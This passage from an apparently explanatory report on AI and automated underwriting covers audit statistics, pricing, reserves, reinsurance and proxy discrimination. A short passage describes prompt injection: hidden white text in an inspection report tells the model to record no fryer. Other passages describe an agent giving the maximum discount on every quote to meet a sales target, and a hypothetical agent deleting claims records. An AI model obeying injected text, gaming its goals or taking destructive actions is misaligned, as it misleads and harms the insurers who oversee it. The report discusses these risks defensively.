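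A customer can't avoid this check by withdrawing, but the insurer may never receive her medical record, because doctors ignore requests and some customers have no regular doctor. *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis* (Pickett and Kachelmuss, 2023) put the chance of finding an electronic record at 30% to 40%. At that rate, an insurer that requested 1,000 records would have received perhaps 350, mostly for people who see doctors often. The sample would include few young men who never have check-ups, even though the system had the least information about them when it accepted them.

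Medical records are also weak on smoking, since doctors tend to write down what patients tell them, but they can show other things that full underwriting would have missed. For example, a doctor's notes may mention a hospital stay for depression, which a blood test wouldn't reveal. The audit then counts an error against the accelerated decision, even though the traditional process might have made the same error. Post-issue audits can therefore understate or overstate slippage, depending on which errors are most common.

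Both methods need a random sample. Insurers also run targeted audits, for example on an agent whose customers all say they don't smoke. These audits find bad policies while the insurer can still cancel them, but mixing their results with the random sample would exaggerate the error rate. Insurers also have quicker warning signs. If the share of applicants who get the best class rises from 30% to 50%, something has probably gone wrong, and the insurer can see the change in the first month.

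### What the audits have found

The best-known results come from Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*. Their employer, Munich Re's US life business, had collected random audits of more than 33,000 people from 30 programmes by the end of 2023. Sixteen programmes supplied holdouts and 18 supplied post-issue audits, including four that supplied both. Sample sizes ranged from 74 people to more than 5,000.

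The auditor chose the same risk class as the accelerated process in 81% of cases. Seeman and Herzog used the remaining cases to estimate mortality slippage, which is the increase in expected mortality over full underwriting caused by putting applicants in the wrong class. They estimated it at 12% from holdouts and 15% from post-issue audits.

Post-issue audits showed more slippage than holdouts, but also more agreement between the two classes. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a follow-up on the same data, reports that the classes matched in 86% of post-issue audits and 77% of holdouts. Holdouts found many small errors, such as a cholesterol reading that rules someone out of the very best class. They also found nine times as many errors in the insurer's favour as audits did, and these cases, where the system had been too strict,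 offset part of the slippage. Audits found fewer errors but more serious ones, including policies issued to people whom the insurer should have declined.

Swiss Re gives less weight to errors in the insurer's favour because a healthy person who gets a mediocre offer will probably buy from a competitor. The insurer may then never collect the extra premium that offsets the slippage on paper, so the true figure for holdouts may be somewhat above 12%.

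Seeman and Herzog also found that 40% of the roughly 1,400 confirmed tobacco users had not disclosed their habit. That is about 560 people, or under 2% of everyone audited. Holdouts produced a nondisclosure rate 1.5 times that of post-issue audits, as expected, since only holdouts include a cotinine test.

Slippage has risen, partly because new programmes have joined the data. But among programmes with several years of audits, more got worse than got better, even though insurers were fixing their rules in response to the audits. Seeman and Herzog suggest that applicants may have offset the improvement by learning that tests were unlikely, which is the adverse selection that critics of automatic acceptance predict. Swiss Re adds that insurers have been waiving tests for a larger share of applicants, and found that programmes accelerating more than half of eligible applicants had twice the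 slippage of those accelerating less than 40%. The two explanations are hard to separate.

Munich Re's follow-up added reasons for the errors but no new cases. Swiss Re's undated study is slightly larger, covering more than 37,000 audited policies from over 25 insurers. It puts slippage at about 15%, with individual programmes ranging from around 5% to over 30%. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, two-thirds of the 26 insurers that answered put their own slippage between 6% and 15%. These sources agree well, but they may not be independent, because insurers often share the same audits with several reinsurers.

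The sources also agree less on the details. All of them find more slippage among men than among women, but Seeman and Herzog put the ratio at 1.25, Gen Re puts it at 1.8, and Pickett and Kachelmuss's figures imply more than 2. Munich Re reports that post-issue audits find high blood pressure more often than holdouts do, and Swiss Re reports the opposite. An insurer can use these studies to estimate the general size of the problem, but it needs its own audits to find where its errors are.

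It also needs to record why each error happened, which only ten of the insurers in Swiss Re's study did. At those ten, understated weight was the most common reason. Substance abuse ranked eighth in frequency but fourth in its effect on slippage, because underwriters would have declined many of those applicants outright.

Since health records reveal so many errors after the sale, it makes sense for an insurer to use them before it too. Munich Re had underwriters assess more than 800 files with and without electronic records. With the records, the process could decide 79% of cases without traditional tests, up from 68%. Of the cases that would have received an accelerated offer without the records, underwriters declined 4% and referred 8% when they had them. But if the system uses a record to make a decision, auditors can't use the same record to check whether the system had enough information.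 The audit would agree closely with the decision even if the record left out something important, so the insurer would still need some blood tests.

### From wrong classes to extra deaths

Actuaries calculate slippage by giving each risk class a relative mortality, where 1.00 is the death rate of a standard applicant. Suppose the system has put 100 people in the preferred class, which has a relative mortality of 0.80, and an audit finds that 85 belong there, 12 are standard and 3 are substandard.

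| Class found by the audit | People | Relative mortality | People × mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 85 | 0.80 | 68 |
| Standard | 12 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Substandard | 3 | 2.00 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 86 |

The average is 86 ÷ 100 = 0.86, while the insurer priced for 0.80:

0.86 ÷ 0.80 − 1 = 7.5%

Fifteen people are in the wrong class, but the three substandard ones account for 4.5 of the 7.5 points. Neither a simple error rate nor the 81% agreement in Munich Re's data would show this.

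The result changes considerably if the audit finds a missed decline, meaning someone the insurer should have declined. Actuaries usually give such a person a relative mortality of 5.00. If one of the three substandard people is a missed decline, the total rises from 86 to 89 and slippage rises from 7.5% to about 11%. In Swiss Re's study, missed declines made up 1.8% of accelerated policies but produced 40% of all slippage.

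The figure of 5.00 is a convention, and Nagel shows how much changing it affects the estimate of expected deaths. If 2% of policies are missed declines, they add 8% to the expected deaths of the whole group if each has five times normal mortality, and 16% if each has nine times.

More recent evidence suggests that no single number works for every health risk. PartnerRe found that applicants with an extremely high reading for GGT, a liver enzyme, had more than 18 times normal mortality in the first year, and that this multiple fell later. Applicants with a body mass index of 50 or more had about five times normal mortality, which changed less over the years. A ten-year policy is therefore more exposed to a missed liver problem than the usual calculation suggests, because much of the extra risk falls in the years it covers.

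### Assumptions inside the percentage

Two RGA papers from 2026 examine what a slippage figure leaves out. In *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, Hu and Pickett (2026) separate the decision to accept someone from the decision about which class to give them. If the system puts an insurable person in too good a class, the insurer collects too little premium, but no extra death occurs because that person would have been in the pool anyway. If the system accepts someone it should have declined, the pool itself gets worse.

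Hu and Pickett then consider the applicants whom a new process declines but the old one would have accepted. The usual formula leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that they are average risks and were wrongly declined. But the new process may have detected something that underwriters used to miss.

Suppose 1,000 people apply. Full underwriting would accept 950 of them, with an average relative mortality of 1.00. The new process accepts 930 of those, declines the other 20, and also accepts 20 people whom full underwriting would decline, with a relative mortality of 5.00. If the 20 it newly declined were average risks, the new pool's mortality is:

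(930 × 1.00 + 20 × 5.00) ÷ 950 ≈ 1.084

Slippage is then 8.4%. If those 20 were as bad as ordinary declines, they accounted for 100 of the old pool's 950 units of mortality, and the other 930 people for only 850:

(850 + 20 × 5.00) ÷ 950 = 1.00

Slippage is now zero, though the decisions are exactly the same. The true figure is probably in between, so *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) gave slippage as a range. An insurer that quotes 8.4% to its board should say which assumption it made.

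In the other paper, Hu and Kocisak question whether a percentage is the right measure. They describe a 35-year-old non-smoker who wants $250,000 of cover for twenty years. The system puts him in the best class, but full underwriting would have rated him standard. The error is large in percentage terms, but because few men his age die, it adds only $69 to the present value of expected claims.

Errors cost far more among older people with large policies. In PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes*, actuaries simulated 1,000 ten-year policies, averaging $1 million each, for 50-year-old men. Typically, nine of the men had lab results that would have led to a decline, and the median cost of missing them was $261,750. That comes to about $29,000 per missed decline, or $262 for every policy.

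Hu and Kocisak would choose between measuring slippage as a percentage and in dollars according to the programme's purpose. If waiving tests brings in new customers, a percentage works well, because slippage is like a discount to win business. If the same people would have bought anyway, the insurer gains only what it saves on tests and staff time, and it should compare that saving with the cost of slippage in dollars. If the saving were $150 per policy, an invented figure, waiving tests would save money on many 35-year-olds but lose money on PartnerRe's 50-year-olds.

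### How many cases to audit

An audit that finds no serious errors is less reassuring than it sounds. If 1% of a system's acceptances are missed declines, the chance that 300 randomly chosen cases include none is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

After a clean audit of 300 cases, the insurer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At the conventional 5.00, a rate of 1% would add four points of slippage, a third of what Munich Re estimated from holdouts. With 3,000 clean cases the limit falls to 0.1%, and in general the limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean cases.

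Most audits find some errors, and the insurer then needs a range for its estimate. *Confusing the Matrix* (Holt and Shubert, 2024), an article in a Society of Actuaries newsletter, shows how to calculate one by bootstrapping. A computer draws 300 cases at random from the 300 audited, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates slippage for the new sample and repeats the process 100,000 times. The middle 90% of the results give the range.

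In Holt and Shubert's invented data, the estimate is 10.9%, but the insurer assumed 8% when it set its prices. With 300 audits, the range around the estimate includes 8%, so the insurer can't say its assumption was wrong. With 3,000 audits and the same mix of errors, the range is narrow enough to exclude 8%, so the insurer knows it has a problem.

Chance variation in a few cases explains most of the difference. Three missed declines among the 300 account for 3.4 of the 10.9 points. If the true rate of missed declines is 1%, an insurer would find one or none in a sample of 300 about a fifth of the time, and its estimate would drop to around 8.6% or less. PartnerRe's simulation shows that a bigger audit doesn't remove this problem. Across 100,000 runs with a typical current programme, the number of missed declines in 1,000 policies was usually between 5 and 13, even though the programme stayed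 the same.

Bootstrapping can't correct for this, because it only resamples errors that the audit has already found. If the original sample contains no missed declines, none of the 100,000 resamples will either, and the resulting range will be misleadingly narrow. Holt and Shubert suggest adding a few missed declines based on industry studies, or at least keeping this limitation in mind.

Pooling several years of data enlarges the sample but can hide a recent change. If slippage was 8% for three years and 20% in the fourth, equal samples give a pooled figure of 11%, which looks like a mild deterioration. Holt and Shubert would split the data whenever the insurer adopts a new model, changes its rules or starts selling through a new partner, even though this makes each estimate less precise. Insurers that let AI systems decide may update them several times a year, so they could have too few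 audits of any one version.

Munich Re's Canadian paper suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year. An insurer with 1,000 gets about 83 a month. If an update causes the system to misread insulin prescriptions in 2% of acceptances, the first month's holdouts have about a four-in-five chance of including at least one such case. One case isn't enough to estimate the error rate, but an underwriter who investigates it may find the fault within weeks. A small insurer with 80 holdouts a year might need a year to come across such a case.

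### Commercial insurance has no blood test

An insurer could hold out bakeries much as it holds out life applicants. Software would pick at random from the bakeries the system was about to insure, and the insurer would send an inspector before issuing the policy. It could also issue the policy first and inspect later, as commercial insurers already do with some buildings. An inspection is as good a check as a lab test for settling whether there is a fryer, how old the wiring is and whether the sprinklers work.

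Surprise inspections are also subject to the same biases. A broker whose client faces one may move the business to another insurer, and brokers with something to hide have the most reason to do so. An owner may also hide a fryer from the inspector by moving it out for the day.

The main difference is that a factory's class and price depend much more on judgement, even after the inspector's report. A life underwriter looks up a blood result in a manual based on decades of deaths, so full underwriting is a fairly solid standard, although Swiss Re warns against treating it as the single source of truth. For factories, the noise audit showed how far apart specialists' judgements can be. If the system charged $170,000 and an underwriter re-prices the factory at $200,000, the insurer doesn't know which of them was wrong.

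Blind re-underwriting can still answer a narrower question. Several underwriters price the same file without seeing the system's answer or one another's. Suppose they are right on average, but their quotes have a standard deviation of 40% of the correct price. The average of three quotes then has a standard deviation of:

40% ÷ √3 ≈ 23%

A perfect system would often differ from the panel by 20% or more on a single file, so such a gap doesn't show that the system was wrong. But across 200 files, the panel's errors mostly cancel out:

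23% ÷ √200 ≈ 1.6%

If the system's prices average 5% below the panel's over those files, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Commercial insurers may therefore be able to detect consistent underpricing, the error that harms them most, long before they can prove that any one price was wrong. They should rotate the underwriters on the panel, because the errors of the same three people would not cancel out.

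Like any test of agreement with experts, this one can't expose a mistaken belief that the whole panel shares, such as the one about fryers and wiring. Only claims can do that, and they arrive fairly soon for a fleet of delivery vans, which has accidents every month, but very slowly for product liability, where a customer may sue years after the policy has ended.

An insurer can also estimate how much factual errors add to expected claims in dollars, as life insurers do. If inspectors visit 100 bakeries that the system classed as counter-service, with expected claims of $2,000 each, and find that 6 have fryers, which raise expected claims to $3,000 each, the average across all 100 is $2,060, a slippage of 3%. This calculation needs a reliable estimate of claims for the misclassified businesses, which insurers lack for unusual risks.

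### How to audit refusals

All these audits start from people the system accepted. Leaving out the others did little harm in most accelerated life programmes, where an applicant who failed the quick route went on to an underwriter and lost only time. But some programmes have no slower route and automatically decline anyone who doesn't meet the criteria, according to Munich Re's 2024 survey. An overpriced offer has much the same effect as a decline, since the customer leaves.

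The most direct check is to have an underwriter fully assess a random sample of refused applications without knowing what the system decided. The insurer should mix in some accepted applications so that the underwriter can't assume every case was a refusal. If underwriters would have accepted 30 of 200 refused applicants, probably between 10% and 20% of the system's refusals are wrong. The insurer can then offer those 30 people cover and get some return on the check. Refused applicants also have good reason to cooperate, unlike the people who withdraw from holdouts.

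Nagel's study uses another source of evidence, death records, which include people whether or not they were insured. Milliman, an actuarial firm, had data on nearly 27 million life insurance applicants from 2008 to 2020, including their deaths. The data did not include the insurers' decisions, so Nagel used risk scores and prescriptions to identify people whom underwriters would probably have declined. Among them, five times normal mortality was a reasonable average for longer policies, but the risk differed between men and women and was concentrated in the early years.

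An insurer could match its own refusals to death records in the same way. Suppose it has refused 5,000 people. If they were as healthy as the customers it accepted, with one in 2,000 dying each year, about 10 would die in four years. If their mortality were five times as high, about 50 would. The insurer could easily tell these cases apart, and much sooner than it could confirm slippage of 15%. But if a fifth of the refusals were mistakes, about 42 would die, which is too close to 50 to distinguish from luck. The insurer can therefore use death records to check that the refused group was generally a bad risk, but not to identify the thousand healthy people in it, so it still needs to underwrite a sample again.

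Commercial insurers have no equivalent of a death record to show what happened to the businesses they refused. If a refused bakery burns down, the claim goes to another insurer or to nobody. An insurer could accept 100 refused bakeries at random and track their claims, but if one in twenty claims each year, that would produce only five claims a year. Sending an inspector to the same 100 bakeries would cost less and show within weeks how many of them the system had misread.

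## What automation does to pricing, reserves and capital

At a 60% loss ratio, an insurer that saves 2 points of premium in expenses loses the whole saving if claims rise by 3.3%:

2 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3%

Suppose that for every $100 of premium the insurer used to pay $60 in claims and $30 in expenses, which left $10 in profit. Automation cuts expenses to $28 and raises profit to $12, but an extra $2 in claims would bring it back to $10. The 100 bakeries that inspectors visited had expected claims of $2,000 each, so at this loss ratio each would pay about $3,333 in premium, and automation would save about $67 per bakery. The six undetected fryers cost an average of $60 per bakery, and a seventh would raise that to about $70, which is more than the saving.

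The saving as a share of premium also depends on the size of the policy. If an underwriter costs $60 an hour and spends two hours on a file, handling it without one saves $120. For the bakery, that is 3.6% of the premium, and a 6% rise in claims would cancel it. For the furniture maker's $200,000 policy, it is 0.06%, and a 0.1% rise in claims would cancel it.

Expenses fall in the first year, but the insurer needs about 3,600 claims to detect a 3.3% rise in claims, using the same two-standard-error test as for life insurance. If one bakery in twenty makes a claim each year, the insurer needs 72,000 bakery-years of data, or more if claims vary a lot in size.

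Insurers have published more about time saved than about financial results. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, released a consultation draft in June 2026 titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It describes a large insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds for an underwriter to review, work that used to take one to three days. The document does not give the effect on expenses or claims. Swiss Re found that fewer than 5% of 187 major insurers had disclosed any financial impact from AI, according to Asia Insurance Post.

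Growth can justify some extra claims. If automation raises sales by 20% and claims per policy by 5%, the insurer's profit on each $100 of premium falls from $10 to $9, but its total profit rises by 8%. If claims per policy rise by 20%, claims and expenses use up the whole premium, so selling more policies adds no profit. Hu and Kocisak accept extra mortality in exchange for more sales only while the business as a whole stays profitable. They also advise insurers to measure slippage separately by age, sum insured and sales channel, because a good average can include a channel that loses money.

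### One shared error or fifty separate ones

An insurer can survive many wrong prices if they are wrong in different directions. Suppose n decision-makers each price an equal share of the business. Each one's prices are off by some percentage, with standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between any two decision-makers' errors. The error in the insurer's average price then has variance:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

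Hiring more people shrinks the second term but not the first. The table uses an s of 20% and an n of 50. Its last column shows the chance that underpricing removes the entire profit, which is $12 per $100 of premium after the saving on expenses. This calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed around the right price and that the insurer sells the same policies whatever it charges.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average error | Chance of losing the whole profit |
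|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.8% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 27% |

A single system that prices everything belongs in the last row, because it is equivalent to fifty underwriters who all make the same mistake. But its s may be much smaller than an underwriter's. If testing has reduced the uncertainty about its average error to 5%, the system is safer than fifty underwriters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, though still riskier than fifty whose errors are independent.

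Underwriters at one company are unlikely to make independent errors, because they share manuals and managers. The noise audit measured only how much their judgments differed, so it can't show how correlated their errors are.

Even fully independent errors cost money, as Sibony pointed out, because customers favour the policies that are too cheap. Suppose the right price is $10,000, but underwriters quote $8,000 to 100 customers and $12,000 to another 100. If 60 customers buy at the low price and 25 at the high one, the insurer collects $780,000 on 85 policies that should have brought in $850,000. Its average policy is then 8.2% too cheap, however many underwriters it employs.

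Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society urged regulators in July to keep such human randomness in mind when they judge AI, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

An insurer that automates therefore exchanges a fairly steady cost for an uncertain one. Its past results already include the cost of its underwriters' noise, and it has had years to adjust its rates accordingly. The cost of a system's shared error may be anywhere from nothing to most of a year's profit.

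### When brokers learn the limits

A consistent system is also easier for brokers to learn. Suppose an insurer lets its system bind bakeries with up to $500,000 of property and sends larger ones to an underwriter, who asks harder questions. A broker could avoid the underwriter by reporting a $560,000 bakery as $499,000. At 40 cents per $100 of insured value, the premium would fall from $2,240 to $1,996, or 11%. Most fires damage only part of a building, so the insurer's expected claims would hardly change unless the policy penalises underinsurance.

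Software that returns a quote in seconds lets a broker change one field at a time until the price drops. Brokers can try this with human underwriters too, but an underwriter may remember the last submission and call the broker about it. Applicants may soon be able to do the same with software. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft told the NAIC committee in August 2026 that he expects people to have personal AI agents that deal with insurers for them. Such an agent could request two hundred quotes in an afternoon and report which answers change the price.

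Systems that read documents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which the FSB draft warns about. In this kind of attack, someone places malicious instructions in the material a model receives. For example, an applicant could add white text to an inspection report, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to record that the premises have no fryer.

An insurer can look for signs of gaming well before claims arrive. If 100 applications normally fall between $480,000 and $500,000 and 95 between $500,000 and $520,000, a year with 160 and 35 suggests that about 60 customers have moved below the $500,000 limit. The insurer can then inspect a random sample of the cases just under it. It can also keep every version of an application and refer any case whose answers changed after the first quote. Keeping the limit secret helps only until brokers have submitted enough cases to work it out,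 and it hinders honest brokers who want to know what the insurer will accept.

Direct measurements of such gaming in underwriting are hard to find, and the rising slippage in older life programmes has more than one possible cause.

### How drift spoils the loss data

A system can also change without anyone outside gaming it. Imsirovic told the NAIC group that the change may be gradual, as a model's performance drifts, or sudden, when a vendor updates it. The FSB draft says that vendors may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice, performance may worsen after a version change, and some systems are difficult or impossible to restore to an earlier state.

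An AI system's capabilities can change even when its model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% with no retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB's final guidance of October 2026 makes a related point about agents, whose capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts.

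Suppose a property database used to leave the wiring field blank when it had no information, and the insurer's system added 10% to the premium of any bakery with a blank field as a precaution. The database supplier then starts filling the blanks with "no known defect", so the system stops adding the 10%. If 30% of bakeries had paid the extra 10%, the average premium falls by about 2.9%, which more than cancels the 2-point saving on expenses.

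The change also distorts the data actuaries will use to set later prices. A year or two later, claims from bakeries with "no known defect" rise because the group now includes buildings with old wiring. An actuary who doesn't know about the supplier's change will conclude that well-wired bakeries have become riskier and raise their rates, and the bakeries that do have good wiring will then leave.

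To prevent this, the insurer needs to store the system's version, inputs and output with every policy. It can then run last year's 5,000 applications through the new version overnight and compare the prices and acceptances, which it can't do with human underwriters. If the new version charges 3% less for the same bakeries, the actuary can allow for that before any claims arrive. The comparison won't show which version was right, and it requires the old inputs exactly as the system received them.

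Agents can cause drift by meeting their goals in ways nobody intended. In its final guidance, the FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", a comparison much like the one Mary Block drew at the NAIC. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now warns that agents don't reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

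Authority limits written for people may not be enough for AI agents. Suppose underwriters may discount a premium by up to 10%, and on average they give 3%. An agent with the same authority and a target for new business could discount every quote by 10%. Each quote would be within the limit, but average premiums would fall by about 7%. The insurer would have to limit the average discount as well as the largest one.

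### What the actuary has to decide

The actuary first has to decide how much to add to prices for expected slippage. Take a bakery with expected claims of $2,000, at an insurer that needs 30% of the premium for expenses and 10% for profit:

$2,000 ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) ≈ $3,333

If automation reduces expenses to 28% but causes 3% slippage, the price becomes:

$2,000 × 1.03 ÷ (1 − 0.28 − 0.10) ≈ $3,323

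Customers get about $10 of the $67 saving, and most of the rest goes to covering the fryers. Through the loading, correctly classified bakeries also pay for the misclassified ones. A competitor that can tell them apart can offer the correctly classified ones a lower price, so a large loading may drive away the customers who are paying for it.

The actuary also has to decide whether past losses are still a guide to future ones. Actuaries routinely restate old premiums at current rates, but a change in who makes the decisions is harder to adjust for, and the correction could be upward or downward. In the example of the $8,000 and $12,000 quotes, the insurer would eventually raise its rate table by about 9% to make up for the 8.2% shortfall. A system that quotes straight from that table, without the noise, would charge everyone about 9% too much.

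Underwriters may also have improved past results in ways nobody recorded. If they turned away clients of a broker who exaggerated the condition of roofs, past claims will be lower than claims on the policies the system writes from the same applications. The actuary can estimate this effect by having the system price old submissions, including those underwriters refused, and asking underwriters to explain the largest differences from their own decisions.

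Reserves are also difficult to estimate. A reserve is money that an insurer sets aside for claims it still expects to pay on cover it has already provided. Before many claims have arrived, actuaries often rely on an expected loss ratio. In the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, they add the expected amount still to come to the claims reported so far.

Suppose the insurer earned $50 million of premium and expects a loss ratio of 60%, or $30 million in claims. It expects 40% of that amount to be reported by the end of the year, so it reserves $18 million for the rest. If undetected drift has pushed the true loss ratio to 66%, total claims will be $33 million and the insurer needs $19.8 million in reserves. It is $1.8 million short, even though reported claims are already higher than expected.

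If an audit by a blind panel finds the system's prices 5% too low, the actuary can raise the expected loss ratio to about 63% without waiting for claims. But if AI also speeds up claims handling, a larger share of claims arrives in the first year, and the actuary may mistake faster reporting for worse business. The NAIC's draft questionnaire has separate questions about AI models that affect reserves and those that affect material information in financial statements.

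An insurer holds capital beyond its reserves to survive results worse than it expected. Imsirovic told the NAIC group that AI does not create a new category of risk. A model that misprices bakeries adds to underwriting risk, while a failed workflow or poor oversight of a vendor's model is an operational risk. But standard capital formulas may not reflect whether one system or fifty underwriters make the decisions. For example, the US formula covers operational risk by adding a flat 3% to the capital required for other risks.

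Insurers therefore have to consider the difference in their own assessments. Large US insurers must produce an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, a report on whether their capital suits their particular risks, and the NAIC draft includes a question about how they include AI in it. In a simple scenario, the loss from a pricing error is the monthly premium multiplied by the percentage of underpricing and the number of months before the insurer corrects it. If an insurer underprices $4 million of monthly premium by 10% for six months, it loses $2.4 million. If it finds and corrects the error after one month, it loses $400,000, so good auditing reduces the capital it needs. For life policies with level premiums, the shortfall would recur every year.

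Some failures are too large for this kind of calculation. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information with an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free storage space. A person can correct the chatbot's mistake, but the insurer might not recover from the deletion. Backups and restricted permissions protect against that better than extra capital does.

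### Actuarial standards

US actuaries who make these decisions must follow the Actuarial Standards Board's standards of practice, three of which are directly relevant to automated underwriting.

| Standard | What it covers | What it means for the bakery system |
|---|---|---|
| ASOP No. 12 | Risk classification | The actuary considers whether a fryer is related to expected claims, and whether the classes invite adverse selection |
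| ASOP No. 23 | Data quality | The actuary reviews the wiring data for reasonableness and consistency, and discloses serious defects |
| ASOP No. 56 | Modelling | The actuary understands the model's purpose and limits, tests it, and discloses reliance on a model built by others |

None of the three standards requires an actuary to audit every record or rebuild a vendor's model. An actuary could probably follow all three and still miss the supplier's change to the wiring field if the new entries looked reasonable and nobody announced it. The standards govern the actuary's work rather than the daily running of the system, so the insurer has to arrange for actuaries to hear about updates.

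Actuarial bodies have mostly argued that existing principles can cover AI. At the NAIC's July 2026 panel, R. Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries called most AI tools a new variation on models that actuaries have used for decades, and cited ASOP No. 56 as a comprehensive guide. He added that insurers using generative AI should be able to show that its output is consistent across repeated runs. Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries warned that very prescriptive rules cannot adapt. He thought it mattered little whether regulators class a generalised linear model as AI, and preferred that the level of scrutiny depend on the risk.

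Liu questioned whether the older models are easy to understand. He said that once a generalised linear model has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, nobody can explain why a weight has the value it does, even though anyone can read it. He recommended tests that work for any model, such as a lift chart. To make one, an actuary might sort policies into ten groups by predicted claims and compare each group's prediction with its actual claims. If the group with the highest predictions has no more claims than the average, the model is failing to separate good risks from bad. A lift chart is slow to reveal a recent change because it needs actual claims.

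### Reinsurers and the rules they priced

Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, usually under treaties that cover every policy meeting agreed terms. The reinsurer doesn't review each applicant. It sets its price after studying the insurer's underwriting rules, and treaties commonly require the insurer to report material changes to those rules. If an insurer sells policies outside the agreed rules, the reinsurer may dispute claims, raise its price or stop accepting new business.

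That arrangement suits a manual that changes once a year. If a vendor updates the system every month, the parties have to agree on what counts as a change in the rules. The insurer could report how each new version's decisions on a fixed set of old applications differ from the previous version's, and the treaty could require the reinsurer's consent if more than, say, 1% of the applications changed class. A small rise in acceptances of people the insurer should decline would not reach that threshold, so the parties would need to count those acceptances separately.

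Slippage can also affect the reinsurer more than the insurer. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $250,000, with 5% slippage, and 200 policies of $1 million, with 20%. It keeps the first $250,000 of each policy and reinsures the rest, and the underlying death rates are the same in both groups. Slippage then averages 7.5% on the insurer's share but 20% on the reinsurer's, which comes entirely from the large policies. The insurer also keeps the savings on medical tests and staff unless the treaty shares them.

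Reinsurers therefore have good reason to examine each programme individually. PartnerRe says its research on severe lab results is the foundation for slippage estimates that reflect what a particular programme can detect. With such estimates, an insurer whose system can detect liver disease from prescriptions might get better terms than one whose system can't, even if both waive the same tests.

### Many insurers, few vendors

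A reinsurer is normally partly protected by having many clients, because their mistakes partly cancel out. By the earlier formula, if 20 insurers of equal size have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the reinsurer's average error has a standard deviation of 2.2%. If the insurers buy their models from the same vendor and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5, that standard deviation rises to 7.2%.

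Supervisors have raised this concern about the whole financial system. The FSB draft says that a few companies often dominate the markets for cloud computing, hardware and general-purpose AI models, and that common models and data can cause firms to behave alike. Its examples concern financial markets, where firms that all sell at once can deepen a crisis. In insurance, a dozen companies might similarly underprice the same type of roof until a hailstorm, then raise their prices or withdraw at the same time.

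The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sees similar dangers. Its *2025 Global Insurance Market Report* lists dependence on outside AI providers among the risks to monitor, and warns that relying on AI without enough human oversight can cause systemic errors. Neither body estimates how likely such errors are. The FSB acknowledged in an October 2025 report that limited data make correlated behaviour and dependence on vendors particularly hard to monitor.

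But insurers shared sources of error long before AI. RGA, where Hu and Kocisak work, gives its client insurers access to its Global Underwriting Manual, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. Using the same vendor doesn't make insurers' decisions identical, either. Two companies can run the same language model with different guidelines, prices and limits. If the model misread prescriptions, both would be affected, but a mistaken rule about fryers in one company's guidelines would affect only that company. A shared vendor may also find errors sooner, because it can learn from every client's audits.

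An individual insurer can't see how many others depend on the same provider, as Imsirovic pointed out. He suggested that each company ask whether it understands how the system behaves, whether it can test and override it, and how hard it would be to replace. US regulators are working on a proposed framework that would have certain vendors of data and models register with them, while insurers remained accountable, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Third Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). Interested parties who commented on the draft objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, and asked for an objective definition of a material change.

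DeMarco mentioned a model that could no longer be exported outside the United States, which would leave a foreign insurer looking for a substitute at short notice. Replacing a vendor may be hardest for the insurers that automated most. The company that went from ten underwriters to two, for example, receives about 200 applications a week. Without its system, the two underwriters could decide about 40.

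## Whether automated decisions discriminate unfairly

An underwriting system can be profitable and still treat some customers unlawfully. Insurers charge people different prices because prices that ignored expected claims would cause adverse selection. The law allows most of these distinctions, such as by age in life insurance or by a bakery's wiring, but forbids some even where they would predict claims. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the state's 2021 insurance law prohibits unfair discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression.

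### Direct use, proxies and unequal outcomes

An insurer uses a protected trait directly when the trait is an input to the decision. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) explains that the EU bans this for gender, so a man and a woman who are alike in every other respect must pay the same premium. An insurer can comply by leaving gender out of the model.

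Leaving a trait out doesn't prevent proxy discrimination, in which another variable stands in for it. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) traces proxy discrimination to two conditions: the trait affects expected cost, and the other variables reveal the trait. Suppose members of group A cost a life insurer $200 a year in expected claims and members of group B cost $300, and owning a home makes no difference within either group. The insurer records home ownership but not group membership.

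| | Group A | Group B | Average expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 800 | 400 | $233 |
| Renters | 200 | 600 | $275 |

A model fitted to these figures charges renters $42 more only because more of them belong to group B. On average, group B pays about $17 more than group A, and a renter in group A pays $75 more than their expected claims.

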